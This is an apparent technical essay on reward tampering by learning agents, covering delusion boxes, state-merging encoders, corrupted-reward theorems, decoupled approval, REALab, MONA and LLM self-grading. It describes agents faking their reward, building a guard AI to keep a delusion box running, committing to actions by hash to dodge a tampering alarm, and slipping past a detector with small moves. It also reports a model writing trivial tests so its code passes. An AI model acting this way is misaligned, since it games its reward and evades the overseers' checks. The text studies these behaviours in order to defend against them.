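An agent in a delusion box cannot see what is happening outside it. Real burglars, unrelated to the simulated ones inside, might break the box and reveal that the diamond is gone. The proposer therefore expected a model to make worse predictions in the tampered state than in the good state. A model that reasons correctly would also account for this risk. It would give a sudden, strange change in its observations a higher probability from the tampered state than from the good one, which would distinguish the two states.

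The proposer's claim holds for the kind of box that causes merging. To pass for state A, a box has to reproduce all the irregularities of a real room, and it may also break down, which makes it harder to predict than the room itself. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent enters the box to predict better, but it programs the box to show a simple sequence. That sequence looks nothing like a real room, so an encoder that predicts observations could tell it from A. Even when a box makes predictions worse, this does not deter an agent whose goal is to reach states near G, because prediction error is used to train its model and is not part of its goal.

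The critic mostly agreed that tampering that never shows any sign is unrealistic. However, if the box fails only rarely, the two states are separate but close, as they are when there is a small chance that someone will discover the picture over the camera.

An agent that foresees a breakdown also has a reason to prevent it. Ring and Orseau consider agents whose own program the environment can alter, so that using the box carelessly may be fatal. In a simplified case where true information about the world still gets through, they argue that the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like one that only tries to survive. It uses the box to fake its reward and keeps watching for danger. A goal-seeking agent would have to blind itself to use the box, so it might first look for a safe state, for instance by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and use the box afterwards.

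In the proposer's extreme version, the agent builds a second AI to guard and maintain the box. The chance of failure becomes negligible, so the tampered state matches the good one after all. The critic saw one advantage for the designers. The first AI has to reason about the guard's reasoning to predict what the guard will do, and the designers can examine that reasoning too.

This reply is weak for reward-only representations. A permanent short circuit makes the reward constant, so it is easier to predict than the reward for a house that visitors sometimes leave dirty. A reward-only encoder has reason to represent a threat only if the threat can change the observed reward. The reply then depends only on the probability of discovery, and if the short circuit is permanent, the agent doesn't even need a guard.

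### The states before tampering

The proposer's remaining reply concedes that the final state looks perfect and relies on the states leading up to it. Building a box and a guard takes many steps. If the human's model rates the intermediate states as bad, a planner that avoids them never gets close to the final state. Slow features are meant to preserve a trace of those states in the final one, whereas this proposal only needs to score the earlier states correctly.

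The critic questioned whether those scores would be correct. If the agent prepares its tampering by a mechanism that the human does not understand, a state leading to tampering may look like one leading to success, and the distance would match it to a state that does lead to success.

The proposer replied that the formula takes a maximum over actions. From a half-built box, some sequence of actions leads to a screen that forever shows impossible images, which no state of the human's model would predict. The fewer steps this takes, the greater the distance from every state of that model. Suppose each step of impossible images adds 1 to the distance before discounting, and γ is 0.9. If n ordinary steps come first, the distance is at least 0.9ⁿ / 0.1, which is about 0.4 for n = 30, 3.5 for n = 10 and 9 for n = 1. The distance therefore rises as the box nears completion and can serve as an alarm.

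Harmless states can also get a large distance. For example, a robot standing beside a real sandwich may be one step away from plugging in a screen that shows nonsense, so its state also gets a distance of at least 9. The critic feared that every state of the machine's model might be close to something impossible in the human's model. The proposer accepted that harmless states would be penalized and suggested giving the AI a smaller range of actions. People might also come to understand some of these states, and their own judgment would then replace the penalty.

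An agent might avoid the alarm by committing itself early. In the critic's example, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions and computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with a different sequence. It then builds a filter between itself and its actuators that blocks any action not matching the hash. After that, no alternative sequence can turn the half-built box into a screen full of nonsense, so the distance never rises. The proposer suspected that such commitments always have a loophole, and added that a reliable one would be valuable to humans, who could use it to make an AI's objective tamper-proof. The exchange did not settle the matter, but both commenters took seriously the idea of recognizing hidden tampering by its resemblance to tampering that people can detect.

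This approach works worst when the encoder keeps only reward. In the three-state example, Start comes before both Success and Tampered, so no score for the preceding state can favor one over the other. In a longer process, the robot might first fetch either glue or a mop. A bisimulation on observed reward separates these two states only if their chances of reward differ, and it records nothing else about them. If gluing works nine times in ten and mopping half the time, the encoder represents holding the glue just as the state more likely to lead to reward. A designer could train the goal to penalize that latent state. But if the robot later found a vacuum cleaner that worked nine times in ten with the same movements, and nothing else affected the reward, the encoder would merge holding the vacuum cleaner with holding the glue, and the goal would penalize cleaning too.

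## Feedback that does not come from the tampered signal

Partition refinement merges Success and Tampered when it compares observed rewards but separates them when it compares intended rewards. A defender of bisimulation can therefore blame the reward, because the method preserves the distinctions that affect the rewards it receives, and here those rewards were wrong. On this view, the designer should look for better feedback and leave the encoder unchanged.

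The reward is at fault, since an agent that learns only from observed reward would fail even without an encoder. But better feedback may not be enough, because the encoder may already have discarded the difference between tampered and genuine states by the time the feedback arrives.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent gets than the best policy for its actual environment would get. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible regret.

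The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Given an intended reward Ṙ and a corruption function C, define

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

The mirror world changes the intended reward of each state from Ṙ(s) to 1 − Ṙ(s), but its corruption function C⁻ reverses the change, so the observed reward is still C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)). An agent therefore receives the same observations and behaves the same way in both worlds, so its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step.

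Suppose the shower robot can divide 100 steps between the clean kitchen and the shower, and observes a reward of 1 per step in either place. In the ordinary world only the kitchen steps earn true reward, and in the mirror world only the shower steps do. If the robot spends n steps in the kitchen, its regret is 100 − n in the ordinary world and n in the mirror world, so it is at least 50 in one of them. Everitt and colleagues point out that baking cakes instead would not help, because the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

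The agent in this theorem sees the full state. The robot knows that the kitchen and the shower are different places, but it does not know which one the designers prefer. A designer can fix that with one reliable statement that showering doesn't count. An agent that represents both places as High has a separate problem, because it cannot apply that statement to one place and not the other.

Limiting the corruption is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues also consider worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, high intended rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even in these worlds, an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about intended reward can do badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best, but in another world with the same observed rewards, that state is among the worst. With 100 states open to corruption, such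 an agent can lose 0.99 in reward per step in the long run.

An agent that picks at random among all the states with high observed reward does better. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 per step on average. This protection relies on genuine states outnumbering corrupt ones, and an encoder changes the count by merging states. If 999 genuine states and one tampered state all give reward 1 forever, the largest bisimulation merges all 1,000 into one latent state. An agent that chooses among latent states then has only that one to pick, and it takes the most reliable route there.

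In 2016, Everitt and Hutter proposed restricting the agent's actions instead. Their agent learns a utility function from reward and takes an action only if the rewards it expects in the resulting states match those implied by its beliefs about utility. Fixing the sensor at 1 normally fails this test, because the agent is then far more certain of a reward of 1 than those beliefs justify. On Low and High, however, "work" and "tamper" can lead to the same two states with the same expected rewards, so the test either permits both actions or forbids both.

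### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower inflates the robot's reward, the robot cannot detect the error from what it learns in other states. Everitt and colleagues therefore define decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′. The report may be blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. Whether a report is corrupt depends on the state in which the agent receives it, so the agent can compare reports about s′ that it received in different states.

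Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which is corrupt. Suppose the agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These reports must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An agent that learns only about the state it occupies would see 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so it couldn't tell whether both are worth 0, both are worth 1, or only the second is worth 1.

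More generally, suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole intended reward function in finite expected time if it can receive reports about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q sources, the correct reports always outnumber the wrong ones.

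Some kinds of feedback meet these conditions more easily than others. An agent that watches a person act mostly learns about states a few steps away, so it may have too few sources for each state. Stories can describe any state and can reach the agent in many places. A supervisor can also evaluate any situation while the agent is back in a secure laboratory. But if the storytellers or supervisors share a bias, their reports are all wrong in the same way, and taking a majority vote gives the same wrong answer.

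The theorem also fits poorly with permanent tampering, the kind that bisimulation merges most readily. In the three-state example, a robot that enters Tampered can't leave to receive a correction and try something else. It has to receive the reports in Start, or the designer has to restart it after each attempt.

Merging states also undermines the majority vote, which works because all correct reports about a state agree. If the agent represents Success and Tampered only as High, correct reports about High are sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, and the agent cannot distinguish this disagreement from corruption.

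### Correct labels and a frozen encoder

Once an encoder has merged Success and Tampered into High, correct labels (1 for Success, 0 for Start and Tampered) can only be averaged over the two states, so High gets 0.5 if they are equally common. If the designer freezes that encoder and the agent plans with the labels instead of observed reward, the agent still tampers, because tampering is worth 0.5 × 8.90 ≈ 4.45 and working is worth 0.5 × 8.18 ≈ 4.09.

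More labels of the same kind would not help. If a share f of the visits to High are genuine, working is worth 8.18f and tampering is worth 8.90f, so the agent prefers tampering for any f above zero. As it tampers more, f falls and the agent expects less from both actions, but its preference does not change.

If the designer retrains the encoder on the labels, which equal the intended reward, partition refinement then separates all three states, and the agent works. In deep bisimulation for control (DBC), the labels raise the target for the distance D between Success and Tampered from 0.99D to 1 + 0.99D, so the distance settles at 100 instead of shrinking to zero. Retraining is needed in the OR example, although the causal-ancestor theorems seemed to imply that it would be unnecessary.

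The designer should therefore train the encoder on reliable labels before freezing it, and only then fit the goal. Retraining works only if the inputs for the tampered and genuine states differ, as the second camera's images do. The designer has to store those images, because the old latent states no longer contain the difference.

Some labels must also stay in the training data if the encoder keeps learning from observed reward. If 1% of DBC's comparisons between Success and Tampered use labels and the rest use observed reward, the average target is 0.01 + 0.99D, and the distance D settles at 1. If the designer then removes the labels, the distance shrinks toward zero again.

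### Decoupled approval

A supervisor can also give feedback on actions. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider a supervisor who rates how good an action is in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers the future, the agent sets its discount factor to zero and tries only to choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step. It then has no reason to prepare for later tampering, but an action that tampers immediately can still inflate its own rating.

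Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, which Uesato and colleagues call the query. It then updates its policy using only the query's rating.

In one of their examples, the supervisor rates a good action 1 and a tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating that arrives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it sees 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering. Suppose instead that it chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and that each action is equally likely. Tampering then adds 10 to half the ratings of each action, so the good action averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the supervisor's original difference of 1.

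The same reasoning applies to policy gradients, a method that raises the probability of highly rated actions. If δ is the true rating of query k and c is the corruption, the expected update is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1, so the last factor is zero and the corruption has no effect on average. This requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the query is. Uesato and colleagues concede that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails, for example, if an action raises only the ratings of queries about that same action.

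Q-learning needs a further correction besides independent sampling. When the agent favors tampering, it also asks about tampering more often, so inflated ratings accumulate on that query. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to ratings of rarely asked queries. In the two-action example, the agent favored the good action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none without decoupling.

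In the three-state example, approval of actions would work even with an encoder that merges Success and Tampered. The supervisor sees the full room and rates "work" above "tamper" in Start. The agent only has to recognize that it is in Low. The agent's goal now depends on actions as well as the latent state, so premise 3 of the merging argument is false.

Merging still causes problems if the merged states require different actions. Suppose the encoder maps holding the glue and holding the vacuum cleaner to the same latent state. The supervisor rates using the vacuum cleaner 1, using the glue −1, and putting either down 0. The agent learns an average rating for using whatever it holds, so it treats both tools alike. Accurate ratings of the earlier choice of tool would prevent much of the damage by discouraging the agent from picking up the glue.

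### Experiments in REALab

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated 3D world without a secure reward channel. It stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like other objects. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, while moving the other corrupts it for every later step.

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting this apple ends the episode. The approval ratings, which did not penalize tampering, came from a network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true reward. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

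| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Observed reward with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate presumably reflects accidents. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over observed reward came from approval and the zero discount. The approval agents without decoupling usually gathered apples until their route took them past a block, and then moved it.

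The results are averages of two training runs, which differed little except for the agent trained on observed reward. On a second task, where the ratings did penalize tampering, all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling mattered more in 1,000 randomly generated decision processes with ten states each, where the corruption was larger than the rewards. Policy gradients with decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the approver's return in all of these processes, while policy gradients with ordinary approval did so in only 35% of them.

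The tampering detector, a network trained on labeled episodes, shows the danger of relying on labeled examples. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. But an agent trained with a penalty from the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. A goal fitted to labeled latent states could fail in a similar way if the agent finds a kind of tampering that the labels do not cover.

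None of these agents used a bisimulation loss, so the experiments do not show how approval works with merged states. The experiments also relied on an approver that had learned from the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent does not carry out, which may be harder than rating visible results.

### Later tests

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested approval without independently sampled queries. The agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer must make without observing what the action leads to. In one grid world, the agent should score with one block but can obstruct a camera and score twice. It learned to obstruct the camera under ordinary reinforcement learning but not under MONA.

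In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases and then code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code passed. With Farquhar and colleagues' method, the model earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

The method does not prevent single-step tampering, as when approval agents moved nearby blocks in REALab. Farquhar and colleagues also found that hacks spread over several steps can return if the ratings depend on outcomes. This limits how a designer can automate the ratings, because a program that waits for the result and rates it by its latent state would approve of tampering whenever the result is High. Ratings made in advance avoid this, but the agent then cannot learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee.

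In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories. In one condition, the model's grade for its own work was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external score determined the reward.

When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, and the gap between grades and external scores was about 0.92. When the grade did not affect the reward, the gap was 0.55 on summaries and close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

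The remaining gap of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence, because the external score for summaries measured their overlap with a reference text, and even good summaries rarely score near 1 on such measures. The experiment shows that much of the inflation comes from linking the grade to the reward. But the models could tamper simply by writing a high number, and the remedy was an accurate external score, which the designer of the cleaning robot does not have.

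### Optimizing the current reward function

Instead of looking for new feedback, a designer can change how the agent uses its existing reward function. An ordinary agent plans for the rewards it will receive, so it can gain by rewriting the function that will produce them. Everitt and Hutter analyze an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, called current-reward-function optimization. At time k the agent predicts future states and scores them all with the function it has now,

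R(sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …,

where Θₖ stands for the function's settings at time k. Rewriting the function changes only later settings, which do not appear in this sum.

In one version of a world with rocks and diamonds, the reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects the function. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its later behavior avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function, and it gathers diamonds after the correction.

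This protection can fail if the reward function takes merged latent states as input. Suppose "tamper" now means rewriting the reward program so that every room counts as clean. The current program, applied to the full state, gives a dirty room a score of 0, so the agent has no reason to rewrite the program. But suppose the program instead uses latent states from an encoder that learned from received rewards, including some from earlier tampering. The clean room and the dirty room with a rewritten program both bring reward 1 forever, so the encoder has merged them into High. The current program gives High a score of 1, so tampering is again worth 8.90, compared with 8.18 for working. The agent tampers even though it never counts the rewards the rewritten program would produce.

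Everitt and Hutter recognize that a reward function can use an agent's beliefs only if those beliefs represent progress on the task. If the agent learns its beliefs by predicting observations, they can be expected to represent that progress only if some possible future observation reveals it. In one of their examples, the agent tapes fake diamonds to its camera but can also remove them, so a good predictive model still represents where the real diamonds are.

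They also warn that changing the predictive model can change which outcomes a fixed reward function rewards. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A designer who retrains an encoder to separate Success from Tampered therefore has to refit the goal to the new latent states.

If the agent tampers by rewriting the program, the designer can get labels for retraining without a supervisor by using a protected copy of the original program to recompute the reward for every stored image. The copy gives the dirty room 0, and an encoder trained on the recomputed rewards separates the two states. This does not work if the agent puts a picture over the camera, because the stored images then show a tidy room and the original program also gives them 1. In that case the designer needs the second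 camera or a person who has seen the floor.
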